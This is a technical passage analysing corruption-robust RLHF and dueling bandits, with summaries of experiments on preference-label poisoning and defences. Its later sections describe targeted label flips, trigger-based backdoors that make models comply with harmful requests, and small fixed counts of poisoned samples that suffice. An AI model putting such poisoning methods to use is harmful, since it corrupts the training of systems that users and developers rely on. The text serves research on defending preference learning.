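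Suppose false labels make raters look indifferent to verse, and training shrinks the difference in the verse output from 1 to 0.1. For the same pair, u falls to 0.07, the next label gets full weight, and the margin shrinks to 0.2. If raters actually prefer the poem by 1, the margin no longer covers their true preference, and the learner may stop comparing poems with prose after very few such comparisons. Recalculating the old comparisons with the new features would help little, since u would still be only 0.10.

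Features that change during training break the proof in two places. One is the limit on false labels, which relies on w·u staying below α in later rounds. This holds when the features are fixed, because u then never rises. But if a false label gets full weight while the verse difference is 0.1, and later training restores the difference to 1, u returns to about 0.7 and the label's influence can be 3.5 times the limit.

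The treatment of honest errors also fails if the learner recalculates the features of past comparisons. The proof multiplies each honest error by features that the learner fixed before it received the label, so the product averages zero. After retraining, a comparison's features may depend on its own label, and the product may no longer average zero, even if every rater is honest.

Existing proofs for neural bandits avoid much of this problem by assuming a very wide network, whose features barely move during training. Oh and colleagues require a width of order T⁶, where T is the number of rounds, down from T¹⁴ in earlier work on neural dueling bandits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network of width 4,096 meets this condition for at most four rounds, and a million rounds would require a width of 10³⁶.

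In their variance-aware version, the labels also influence the weights. It divides each comparison's loss by the predicted variance of its label, so a comparison predicted at 50% gets a weight of 4 and one predicted at 95% gets a weight of 21. This is efficient when no labels are falsified. But a flipped label does the most damage in a one-sided comparison, and this weighting would count it about five times as much as a flipped label in an even comparison.

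Other recent work covers parts of the problem. *Robust Neural Contextual Bandit against Adversarial Corruptions* proves a regret bound for very wide networks when an adversary falsifies numerical rewards, using a modified form of gradient descent. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) covers neural networks and comparisons, but it addresses late labels rather than false ones. It corrects for missing labels by giving more weight to the received labels that were less likely to arrive in time. If only 20% of labels of some kind arrive, each of them counts five times, and a false label among them would too. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* lists robust defences for linear, Lipschitz and non-stationary bandits but none for neural dueling bandits, although the list is not exhaustive.

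### A linear last layer on frozen features

A developer can prevent false labels from changing the features by training the network on trusted data, freezing it, and fitting only the final linear layer to the new comparisons. The features are then known in advance, so RCDB can calculate its uncertainties exactly. This is the best case for the linear model, because a large network's hidden state may describe an answer well enough for a linear reward to be nearly correct.

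The corruption budget then counts only false labels used to fit the last layer. If false labels in the earlier data trained the network to ignore verse, later comparisons cannot restore the information missing from the features. The budget does not include this loss, which is an error in the model.

Periodic retraining is a compromise. Suppose a developer freezes the features during each of 50 weekly batches, retrains the network between batches, and starts each design matrix from scratch. With d = 20, the clean part of the bound is 20 × √20,000 per batch, or about 141,000 in total, which is seven times the 20,000 for features that never change. If the developer knows that each batch contains at most 20 flips, the corruption terms add up to 20,000. If the developer knows only that there are at most 1,000 flips overall, they might all fall in one batch, so the developer must set the tolerance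 at 1,000 for every batch, and the corruption terms add up to a million.

### The bound with 4,096 features

If a reward model's hidden state has d = 4,096 entries, d√T is 4.1 million over a million rounds. Regret in the linear bandit cannot exceed one million over those rounds if every answer is at most 1 worse than the best, so the bound for honest feedback is uninformative until about 17 million rounds. The corruption term dC reaches one million at about 244 flipped labels.

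Only five labels in a million could be false if the corruption part of the average loss is to stay at 0.02, as in the running example. The problem is worse with comparisons, where RCDB's corruption term reaches the largest possible regret at about 100 flips when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The hiding attack shows that a penalty of order dC does occur with d unrelated options, but a language model's answers are seldom unrelated.

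In the linear proof, d bounds the logarithm of the determinant of the design matrix, which grows mainly with the directions in which the chosen options vary. Effective dimension is meant to count only those directions. A simple version counts the directions whose squared feature values sum to more than the starting value λ over the whole run.

Suppose λ = 1, feature vectors have length 1, and each direction has 10% less variation than the one before. About 110 directions then pass the threshold in a million rounds. Replacing 4,096 with 110 makes the clean term 110,000, and the corruption term reaches a million at about 9,100 flips. If the variation in the i-th direction is instead proportional to 1/i², about 780 directions pass, and the corruption term reaches a million at about 1,300 flips.

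*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for comparisons with no falsified labels. The final policy's worst shortfall is of order √(d̃/T), where d̃ is the effective dimension and T is the number of comparisons. With a million comparisons, √(d̃/T) is about 0.01 for d̃ = 110 and 0.06 for d̃ = 4,096.

The effective dimension d̃ may be small in past data but grow later. An optimistic learner favours uncertain pairs, so it explores the directions that vary least in that data, which can raise d̃. New prompts can also raise it. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb et al., 2024) shows that existing regret bounds for neural bandits either grow linearly with T in the worst case or require prompts drawn independently from one distribution.

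Developers can measure d̃ for a frozen reward model from the hidden states of the pairs it has compared. With T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, d̃ must be at most 50 for the numerical-reward bound to be no more than a tenth of the largest possible regret of one million. For comparisons with rewards between −1 and 1, the corresponding limit is about 21. Using effective dimension could therefore make the bound useful, but only if the hidden states vary in very few of their thousands of directions.

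### Model error as corruption

The true reward is rarely exactly linear in frozen features. Let ε now denote the model error, meaning that the best linear model is wrong by at most ε on every option. Like a bias that raters share, this error counts as corruption with C = εT, so CW-OFUL's penalty is dεT. He and colleagues contrast this with algorithms designed for model error, whose penalty is √d·εT. Earlier work proved that √d·εT is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

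With ε = 0.001 and a million rounds, the two penalties are 20,000 and 4,500 for d = 20, and 4.1 million and 64,000 for d = 4,096. The general corruption result is valid but looser than necessary here, because it also covers an adversary who concentrates all 1,000 units of error in a few damaging rounds.

Uncertainty weighting protects against that concentration, but ordinary regression is enough when the error is small in every round. The penalty for ordinary regression is √d·C_r, where C_r is the root measure, which gives large changes extra weight and is at most εT here. The adversarial penalty grows faster with d because an adversary can make a much larger change in a single round.

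The remaining √d comes from small errors that hide a good option. In 4,096 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have an inner product of about 1/64 in absolute value. A linear model that assigns one answer a reward of 64ε therefore assigns a typical other answer a reward of about ε in absolute value. If the other answers have reward zero, the model is still accurate to within about ε. But the learner observes only zero rewards until it happens to try the good answer, so it can lose up to about 64ε per round.

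Adding features may reduce model error, but it also increases d. Going from 20 to 80 features lowers the penalty √d·εT only if the error falls by more than half. Under the adversarial bound dεT, the error has to fall by more than three quarters.

For comparisons, the relevant error is in the preference probabilities. If they are off by 0.001 in every round, the errors add up to 1,000 over a million rounds, which uses up the free tolerance of √T even if no one flips a label. Detecting an error that small in one kind of pair at two standard errors would take about a million comparisons of that kind.

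### What replaces the dimension in a nonlinear model

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extends the additive penalty to numerical rewards that need not be linear. The learner knows a class of possible reward functions in advance. If the class contains every network of a given architecture, as it may, learning features means choosing a function from the class.

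The eluder dimension takes the place of d. An option is independent of earlier options at scale s if two functions in the class can differ by more than s on it while the root sum of their squared differences over the earlier options is at most s. The eluder dimension at scale s is the length of the longest sequence in which every option is independent of those before it, at one common scale no smaller than s.

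For a linear class, this length is about d, up to logarithms. If the reward may also depend on products of two features, it is of order d², or 400 for 20 features. Writing D_E for the eluder dimension and N for the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class closely, Ye and colleagues obtain regret of order

√(T·D_E·ln N) + D_E·C.

For a linear class, ln N is also about d, so this is again d√T + dC. In the example with products of features, both D_E and ln N are about 400. With T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, each term is about 400,000, compared with 20,000 in the linear example.

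The learner measures its uncertainty about an option z as the largest value of

|f(z) − f̂(z)| / √(λ + Σw_i(f(z_i) − f̂(z_i))²)

over all functions f that still fit the data, where f̂ is the current best fit. The weight depends on this uncertainty in the same way as in CW-OFUL. An option is uncertain if a function that agrees with f̂ on the past can disagree with it on z.

False labels affect this measure because they influence both f̂ and the set of functions that fit. But the learner sets each weight using only earlier labels, and with high probability the true function stays in the set, so the measure is never smaller than the value for the true function. In the poem example, the set would still contain a network whose verse output responds strongly, because the few comparisons with poems could not rule it out. The uncertainty about poems would remain high even if the best-fitting network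 ignored verse.

Learned features are therefore compatible with an additive penalty. The difficulty is searching over all networks that fit the data, and a design matrix from one trained network does not replace that search. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) shows that even calculating a closely related ratio is NP-hard for general classes, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all of them.

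The eluder dimension of a flexible network can also be huge. If a class of reward functions can make a separate exception for each of 100,000 kinds of prompt, its eluder dimension is at least 100,000, because knowing the reward for one kind does not determine the reward for the others. With ten false labels, D_E·C is then at least a million. The actual damage may be far smaller, since ten false labels cannot corrupt 100,000 separate exceptions.

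*OPRIDE* (2026) bounds the shortfall of a policy learned from a fixed dataset with Bradley–Terry labels by applying the eluder dimension to reward differences between two trajectories. Adding uncertainty weighting would presumably give a penalty of order D_E·C/κ for comparisons, but an efficient algorithm would still need a practical way to calculate the uncertainty.

### A simpler method with C under the square root

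Qin and Zhang avoid much of the difficult search. Their algorithm fits a reward function by ordinary regression and uses the same fit for a whole batch. For each prompt, it samples answers with probabilities that balance high predicted reward against coverage of the alternatives. In several standard cases, including linear rewards, a simple upper bound on the coverage ratio makes these probabilities easy to calculate. About 20 fits are enough for a million rounds, or four or five if the learner knows T in advance. Refitting this rarely is closer to how developers train reward models than updating after every label.

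If an adversary corrupts C rounds, the regret is of order

√(T·D·(C + ln|F|)),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class and D measures how hard it is to explore. For linear rewards, D is d. The budget is under the square root and multiplied by T, so the penalty is not additive. With D = ln|F| = 20, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the bound is about 143,000. Honest feedback gives 20,000.

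The adversary also differs from the one in RLHF. It must choose which rounds to corrupt before the run starts and set the rewards before the learner picks an answer. But it may also replace the prompts in those rounds, which a count of flipped labels does not include. Honest prompts must come independently from one distribution, and the rewards are numerical.

For model error, the same method achieves a penalty of √D·εT, which matches the best rate for linear rewards. The table compares the penalties for D = D_E = 20 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

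| Method | 1,000 rounds corrupted | Error of 0.001 in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Qin and Zhang | 141,000 | 4,500 |

Both columns have C = 1,000. Uncertainty weighting does better when the changes are concentrated, and ordinary regression does better when they are small and evenly spread. A developer who expects both a slightly wrong model and a few dishonest raters cannot get the better figure in both columns with one method.

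Qin and Zhang also show that worst-case measures such as the eluder dimension can make a problem look far harder than it is. In one example, which has no adversary, the rewards of a few options encode which of many other options is best. With a code of length 20, a measure related to the eluder dimension can exceed 260,000, but a learner that tries the code options first needs few observations. If the class has 2²⁰ functions, their method has regret of about 65,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

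### When the link function is wrong

The proof for comparisons assumes that the expected label is exactly σ(θ*·z), where σ is the link function, θ* the true reward weights and z the difference in features. Oh and colleagues allow several links, including Bradley–Terry and the similar Thurstone–Mosteller curve, but the learner must be given the correct one. A neural network can learn a complicated reward and still use the wrong curve to convert it into probabilities.

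Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry curve but answer at random 10% of the time, and the fitted model doesn't account for this. At a true reward difference of 1, the better answer wins 70.8% of comparisons, so the fitted difference is 0.89. At a true difference of 5, it wins 94.4%, so the fitted difference is 2.8. Ignoring the random answers therefore shrinks large differences much more than small ones.

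This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one unit of accuracy is worth 5 and one unit of politeness is worth 1, and the model learns each weight from comparisons that vary only that feature by one unit. It then scores an answer with four extra units of politeness at 3.5 and an answer with one extra unit of accuracy at 2.8, so it ranks the more polite answer higher, although the true values are 4 and 5. In the proof, the errors no longer average zero around the model's predictions, so the mismatch counts as corruption in every affected round.

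The mismatch matters less when the two answers have similar rewards, because any smooth link is almost a straight line over a small range. A wrong link then mainly changes the scale of all rewards. If 10% of labels are random, small differences shrink to about 90% of their true size, but their order stays the same. A good learner increasingly shows close pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model is reasonable for much of an online run. The mismatch still affects early comparisons and obvious ones, unless the model includes the rate of random labels.

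### Preferences that no single reward can explain

Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. No single reward can be higher for A than B, higher for B than C, and higher for C than A. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the answers equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by 0.1, which adds up to 100,000 over a million comparisons.

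Adding features doesn't help, because a reward model of any size scores each answer separately. The proof fails from the start because no true weights θ* exist, and there is no best answer to measure regret against. Di and colleagues list alternatives from the dueling-bandit literature. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options. A von Neumann winner is a random mixture that wins at least half of its comparisons with any single option. In this example, the mixture chooses A, B and C equally often.

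When preferences are close to transitive, however, fitting a single reward protects against false labels. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model holds. A then beats C 69% of the time. An adversary can make A and C look even by reversing 19 of every 100 comparisons between them. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted model still gives A a reward 0.27 higher than C's, because the other two pairs provide evidence that A is better. A learner that treated every pair separately would rate A and C as even.

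Cycles can also arise when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. A single reward cannot fit these majorities because the raters want different things.

Mixed aims among raters can cause problems even without a cycle. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a concise answer by 1, and 30% prefer a detailed answer by 3. The concise answer wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, but the detailed answer's average reward across raters is 0.2 higher. Whether the model is wrong depends on whether the developer wants to follow the majority vote or maximise average reward, assuming that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared at all.

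A vendor could reverse the result by choosing different raters, without falsifying any labels. If the share of raters who prefer concise answers falls from 70% to 66%, the detailed answer wins slightly more than half of the comparisons. Every rater reports their own preference honestly, so no labels are flipped, and a budget that counts only flips doesn't cover this change.

The single-reward model is easiest to defend when the developer draws raters at random from the intended users and wants a summary of their choices. Individual differences then average out around the pool's preference probability, although a Bradley–Terry curve may fit that probability poorly. If group membership is known, the developer can give each group its own reward weights. In the linear example, using five groups with 20 features each raises d from 20 to 100, and the corruption term for 1,000 false observations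 rises from 20,000 to 100,000. The developer must still decide how to combine the groups' rewards.

### A false rule for one prompt in 100,000

The earlier attack on a rare kind of prompt added little to regret, and an even rarer target adds almost nothing. If a false rule applies to one prompt in 100,000, such as questions about one medicine, a million comparisons contain about ten of these prompts. With rewards between −1 and 1, the total loss is about 40 even if both answers shown are always as bad as possible, while the benchmark bound in the running example is 40,000.

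An adversary can use ten flips to falsify every comparison for this rule, and could use 1,000 to do the same for 100 unrelated rules that are equally rare. If the released model answers a billion prompts, each rule applies about 10,000 times. How much those answers matter depends on what the rule does, and regret reflects that only through the reward scale.

Qin and Zhang prove a bound on regret for each prompt separately and suggest that such bounds could help guarantee the quality of treatment for every patient. The bound includes the squared error of the fitted reward on that prompt, but regression guarantees a small squared error only on average. With honest feedback and ln|F| = 20, the guaranteed average after a million rounds is about 20 in a million. All of that error could fall on one kind of prompt, so if squared errors cannot exceed 1, the guarantee is informative only for kinds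 that make up more than one prompt in 50,000. With 1,000 corrupted rounds, the threshold rises to about one in 1,000.

A linear model with 20 shared features can resist a rare false rule about one medicine because it has no feature that singles out that medicine. Ten flipped labels hardly affect weights learned from a million comparisons. But the same limitation prevents the model from learning a legitimate exception, such as a warning needed only for that medicine. A neural reward model can represent either rule, and only experiments on conditional behaviour can show how few labels it needs to learn one.

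If the features were frozen and included one for the medicine, the developer would at least be able to see the problem. With the settings of the running example, ten comparisons receive so little weight that the margin of error for that feature is still about 8.8, over four times the range of possible rewards. The developer could then send prompts about the medicine to trusted raters. If the features are learned, the network may initially treat these prompts like ordinary medical questions, so their labels receive nearly full weight. Training on the false labels can then create the medicine feature that the weighting rule needs.

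## What experiments with falsified preference data show

If the linear penalty carries over to reward models, twice as many false labels should do about twice as much damage. Experiments can test this by training the same model on data with different numbers of false labels. Few measure regret, and most instead report how often a model ranks test pairs correctly or how good its answers are after training. The results depend on the measure, and even more on which labels the researchers falsify.

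### Random flips

Random flips, as in Saha and Gaillard's simulations, shrink the better answer's lead without changing which answer is better. Flipping a random share s of the labels multiplies the lead over 50% by 1 − 2s, so the lead falls linearly and reaches zero only when half the labels are flipped. A test that checks only which answer scores higher may therefore show little damage even when many labels are flipped.

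*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how randomly flipped labels affect reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of 160,800 comparisons of an AI assistant's answers. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels and trained two networks, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion. Flipping 10% of the labels (16,080) lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of the labels flipped (48,240) and fell to chance at 50%.

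The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers shrank much sooner. It halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for DeBERTa (about 26,200 flips) and 32.6% for Gemma (about 52,400). By the formula above, it should halve at 25% when the two answers are close in quality and at about 15% when their true rewards differ by 3. DeBERTa falls within this range, but Gemma's score difference took more flips to halve than the formula predicts, possibly because a single pass through the data did not fit the labels fully.

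Individual rankings changed even though accuracy stayed stable. With 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, although a new random seed alone would probably have changed some of these rankings. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and at 50% the picks were no better than random ones. Yet even the model trained with 50% of the labels flipped gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates rose, so a developer looking only at those scores would not have noticed the problem.

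Asking annotators to confirm their choices may not catch false labels either. In another experiment, Wu showed 50 annotators the answer they had rejected and told them it was the one they had chosen. They noticed the switch in only 9% of 200 cases.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, may also tolerate moderate random noise. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An answer's implicit reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since the start of training. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) flipped up to 20% of the labels at random when training Llama-2 7B on more than 170,000 dialogues. They scored the trained models from 0 to 2, where 1 means as many wins as losses against the starting model,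 and the scores at all noise levels lay within about 0.05 of one another. With 800 test prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.03, so the experiment cannot show the shape of the relationship between the share of flipped labels and the score.

### The same number of flips, chosen for effect

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* compares random label flips with deliberately chosen ones. It trains a policy that is linear in 384 frozen features on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit answers, with 48,000 (30%) of the labels flipped. The paper measures damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when this policy gives 100 candidate answers the same probabilities as a policy trained on clean data. Random flips produced a divergence of 0.041. Flipping the pairs with the largest feature differences raised it to 0.155. Flips chosen to push the policy towards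 a particular target raised it to 0.289, about seven times the random figure.

Smaller experiments varied the number of targeted flips among 6,000 training pairs.

| Flipped labels | Reddit answers | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (5%) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 600 (10%) | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 1,200 (20%) | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| 1,800 (30%) | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.071 |

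Flipping six times as many labels increased the KL divergence by a factor of seven to eight. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in score differences, so the typical shift grew by a factor of less than three. The additional flips therefore moved the scores less per flip than the earlier ones had. An attacker who uses the most effective flips first would produce this pattern.

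Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that each flip in this linear version of DPO changes the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, by a fixed vector of length at most 2β. Shifting the gradient by a total length G therefore takes at least G/(2β) flips. This agrees with the bandit proofs, in which the influence of false labels grows at most in proportion to their number. An attacker can succeed with that few flips only if the dataset contains enough pairs whose flips push the gradient in the same direction.

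The harm from each additional flipped label can shrink quickly. *SAFER* (2025) tested Llama-3.2 reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters after a small, deliberately chosen share of labels was flipped. In one series of results, the score on chat questions fell from 88.8 at 0.5% flips to 79.6 at 1%, 63.7 at 2.5% and 57.5 at 5%. The score on safety questions fell from 89.9 to 77.7 over the same range. The chat score fell by about 18 points per percentage point of flips between 0.5% and 1%, and by about 2.5 points between 2.5% and 5%. A straight line fitted to the higher flip rates would greatly underestimate the harm from the first few hundred flips in a large dataset.

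### How a linear shift can produce a threshold

In robot simulations, Bukharin and colleagues found that performance collapsed suddenly as more labels were reversed. The policy kept producing new behaviour for comparison, and a program labelled it using the true reward. In each batch of 64 comparisons, the program then reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest reward differences. The researchers report the return of the best policy from each run as a percentage of the return achieved by training on the true reward. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, this was 94% with 4 reversed labels per batch, 84% with 8 and 9% with 16. For a four-legged robot, it was 88%, 75% and 21%. A one-legged hopper reached only 19% with 4 reversed labels.

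A simple calculation suggests where the threshold comes from. If the reward is linear and all scores start out equal, each label pulls the fitted reward towards or away from the true one in proportion to the pair's reward difference. If these differences are normally distributed, the largest eighth account for 31% of the total pull, so reversing their labels leaves 38% of the original pull towards the true reward. The largest quarter account for 52%, so reversing their labels makes the total slightly negative. Each flip reduces the total, but the policy fails once the total changes sign.

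Wu found the opposite about which flips are worst. With 30% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, choosing the pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal and changed 40% of DeBERTa's rankings. Choosing the pairs with the largest differences changed only 23%, close to the 20% for random flips. Human data come without true rewards, so Wu had to use estimated differences, and the pairs with the largest estimated differences may not have had the largest true ones. The two experiments don't show which labels an attacker of a language model would do best to flip.

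The damage can also look gradual by one measure and sudden by another. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B with DPO and chose which labels to flip by a rule based on features of the answers, such as length. They used about 42,500 pairs from HH_Golden, where the answers differ greatly in quality, and a similar number from UltraFeedback. They measured the win rate against the model before preference training, so a value below 50% means that training made the answers worse.

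| Flipped labels | Accuracy, HH_Golden | Win rate, HH_Golden | Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| about 4,250 (10%) | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| about 8,500 (20%) | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| about 12,700 (30%) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| about 17,000 (40%) | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

On HH_Golden, flipping the first 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 5 points but win rate by 53 points, and further flips changed the win rate much less. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell steadily while the win rate showed no clear trend. The UltraFeedback run without flips also used a larger dataset of 61,100 pairs, so the first drop in accuracy could be due to the flips or to the smaller dataset in the later runs. A developer could not have predicted answer quality from accuracy on either dataset.

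### Behaviour tied to a trigger

False preference data can also teach a model to behave differently only when the prompt contains a particular phrase or other signal, called a trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, falsified a reward model's training data to produce a language model that complies with harmful requests when the trigger is present. This kind of attack may leave the reward model's rankings almost unchanged for prompts without the trigger.

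*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models with DPO. In one experiment, 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs, or about 4,800, rewarded answers that mentioned a particular company, politician or political topic after a trigger. Such mentions increased by an average of 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the trigger, most models differed from clean ones by less than 2 points. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, while in the Yi-1.5 family the larger model was more resistant.

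A count of flipped labels does not measure these attacks properly, because the attacker rewrites the preferred answer and adds the trigger to the prompt. An adversary in the bandit protocols cannot change the answers or the prompt.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose roughly in a straight line with the share. In their fitted line for Llama-3-8B and one company, the frequency starts at 0.06% and is multiplied by 4.2 with each additional percentage point of poisoned data, about 1,600 pairs. It reaches 0.25% at a poisoned share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The model hardly changes at the lowest doses, and most of the increase comes above 3%. This seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change behaviour substantially.

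The fits are also too unreliable to extrapolate. For the same model and a politician's name, the line passes 100% at a poisoned share of 2.7%, so the true curve must flatten before that point. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the line for the company gives 6.5% at a share of 3%, while the main experiment found an increase of 65 points. The choice of trigger can matter more than the poisoned share. With 3% poisoned data, the increase for the company in Llama-3-8B ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers.

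A model can also learn a false preference without acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train a Pythia model and a Qwen model on HH-RLHF data in which 10% of the pairs rewarded a negative attitude towards AI. After training, both models gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative in nearly all of these pairs, but the attack succeeded in only 30% of tests for the Pythia model and 7% for the Qwen model. DPO changes the relative probability of two given answers, and a model may generate neither of them. Counting the false comparisons a model has learned can therefore overstate the change in its behaviour.

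### Is it the number or the share that matters?

With a fixed dataset, the number of poisoned pairs and their share rise together, so *PoisonBench* cannot show which one matters. Separating them requires keeping the number constant while adding clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

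When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on example answers, they also found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples an attack needed. This supports measuring corruption by a count such as C. Even if only 0.001% of the data is false, a developer still needs to know how many samples that is.

A likely reason is that clean data contain no examples of the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against the false rule. With general preferences, every honest comparison of accurate and inaccurate answers counters a false one. Yang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which an attacker trying to steer the whole policy must add false comparisons in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The two results are compatible because the attacks have different aims.

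The experiments by Souly and colleagues test pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers, not preference learning. In those settings, the model learns to reproduce the poisoned text itself. A preference label only ranks two answers, and the models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* show how much such a ranking can differ from what the model itself writes. In RLHF, the reward model must also learn the false rule, and the rule affects the policy only if the policy produces answers that the rule rewards. A comparable test would keep the number of poisoned comparisons at 250 and increase the honest ones from, say, 10,000 to a million.

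The additive regret bound could hold even if the same number of falsified preference labels were enough, because prompts containing the trigger, like those about the rare medicine, would add almost nothing to regret.

### Defences that use the labels

R3M, a method by Bukharin and colleagues, treats false labels as rare outliers. It gives each comparison its own correction, which it adds to the score difference before calculating the probability of the recorded label. A penalty λ on the size of the corrections keeps most of them at zero. A label gets a nonzero correction only if the model gives it a probability below 1 − λ, and the correction then limits the label's influence on the reward model to λ. With λ = 0.5, for example, a label with a probability of 12% has an influence of 0.5 instead of 0.88.

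Like the trimming step of Mandal and colleagues, this rule can also reduce the influence of honest but surprising labels. The researchers prove that R3M's squared error in the reward contains a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of false labels and n the number of comparisons. The error therefore grows at most with the square root of the false share, and it goes to zero if that share falls to zero as the dataset grows.

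In the robot simulations, R3M helped most against errors in close comparisons. At the highest level of this noise, it raised the hopper's best return from 36% to 65% of what the true reward achieves. But when 16 of every 64 labels were false and concentrated on the pairs with the most obvious answers, HalfCheetah improved only from 9% to 21%, because correct labels look like outliers once false labels dominate the fit.

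With Llama-2 7B and no added label flips, R3M raised the win rate over the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Each gain is a little under two standard errors if the test results are independent. R3M also scored higher than ordinary DPO when the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random.

Xu and colleagues instead estimate a separate flip probability, ε, for each pair. A small model predicts ε from the lengths of the answers, their probabilities under the language model and the difference between their scores. Training replaces p, the probability of the recorded label without flips, with (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). When ε exceeds 50%, the label counts as evidence for the opposite preference.

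On HH_Golden, this defence kept Pythia's accuracy above 98% at every flip rate tested, and its win rate was still 78.6% with 40% of the labels flipped. For Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO. However, the flips in these tests followed a rule based on features of the answers, and the defence relied on a pattern in the answers' lengths. It would have much less signal to use if an adversary's flips were unrelated to length.

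A defence against random noise can increase the damage from deliberately chosen flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tested several defences on the 160,000 Reddit comparisons with 48,000 labels flipped. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean data, so lower is better.

| Method | Random flips | Largest feature differences | Targeted flips |
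|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Removing high-impact pairs | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Down-weighting high-impact pairs | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Down-weighting and penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

The correction for random noise has the same weakness as the rescaling that compensates for privacy protection. At the known flip rate of 30%, the correction multiplies the effect of every flip on the gradient by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Under the targeted attack, it produces almost four times the divergence of ordinary DPO.

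### The closest test of uncertainty weighting

Like uncertainty weighting, the down-weighting in the table does not use the labels, so a flipped label cannot change which pairs get less weight. It ranks pairs by the size of their feature difference, which determines how far a flip could move the gradient, and gives the highest-ranked pairs less weight. Uncertainty weighting also depends on how much the learner has already explored a direction, so it would give full weight to a large difference in a well-explored direction and might give less to a small difference in a rarely explored one.

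Down-weighting reduced the divergence by more than half when the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, but it increased the divergence slightly under the targeted attack. It down-weighted only 42% of the targeted flips and also discarded information from honest labels. Adding a penalty for leaving the starting policy reduced the divergence to 0.123, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, so the weighting contributed little against this attack. If a developer used the same settings as a precaution and the data were clean, down-weighting alone would cause a divergence of 0.007.

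Another experiment used a small neural policy on frozen features. The policy's response to a flipped label changes during training. With 1,800 targeted flips among 6,000 labels, the penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.141. Adding down-weighting lowered it to 0.128, and recalculating the weights every 500 steps lowered it to 0.122. This suggests that weights based on potential impact can still help when a network is not linear. The experiment did not test the harder case in which false labels also change the features.

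### Regret in a live loop and adversaries who adapt

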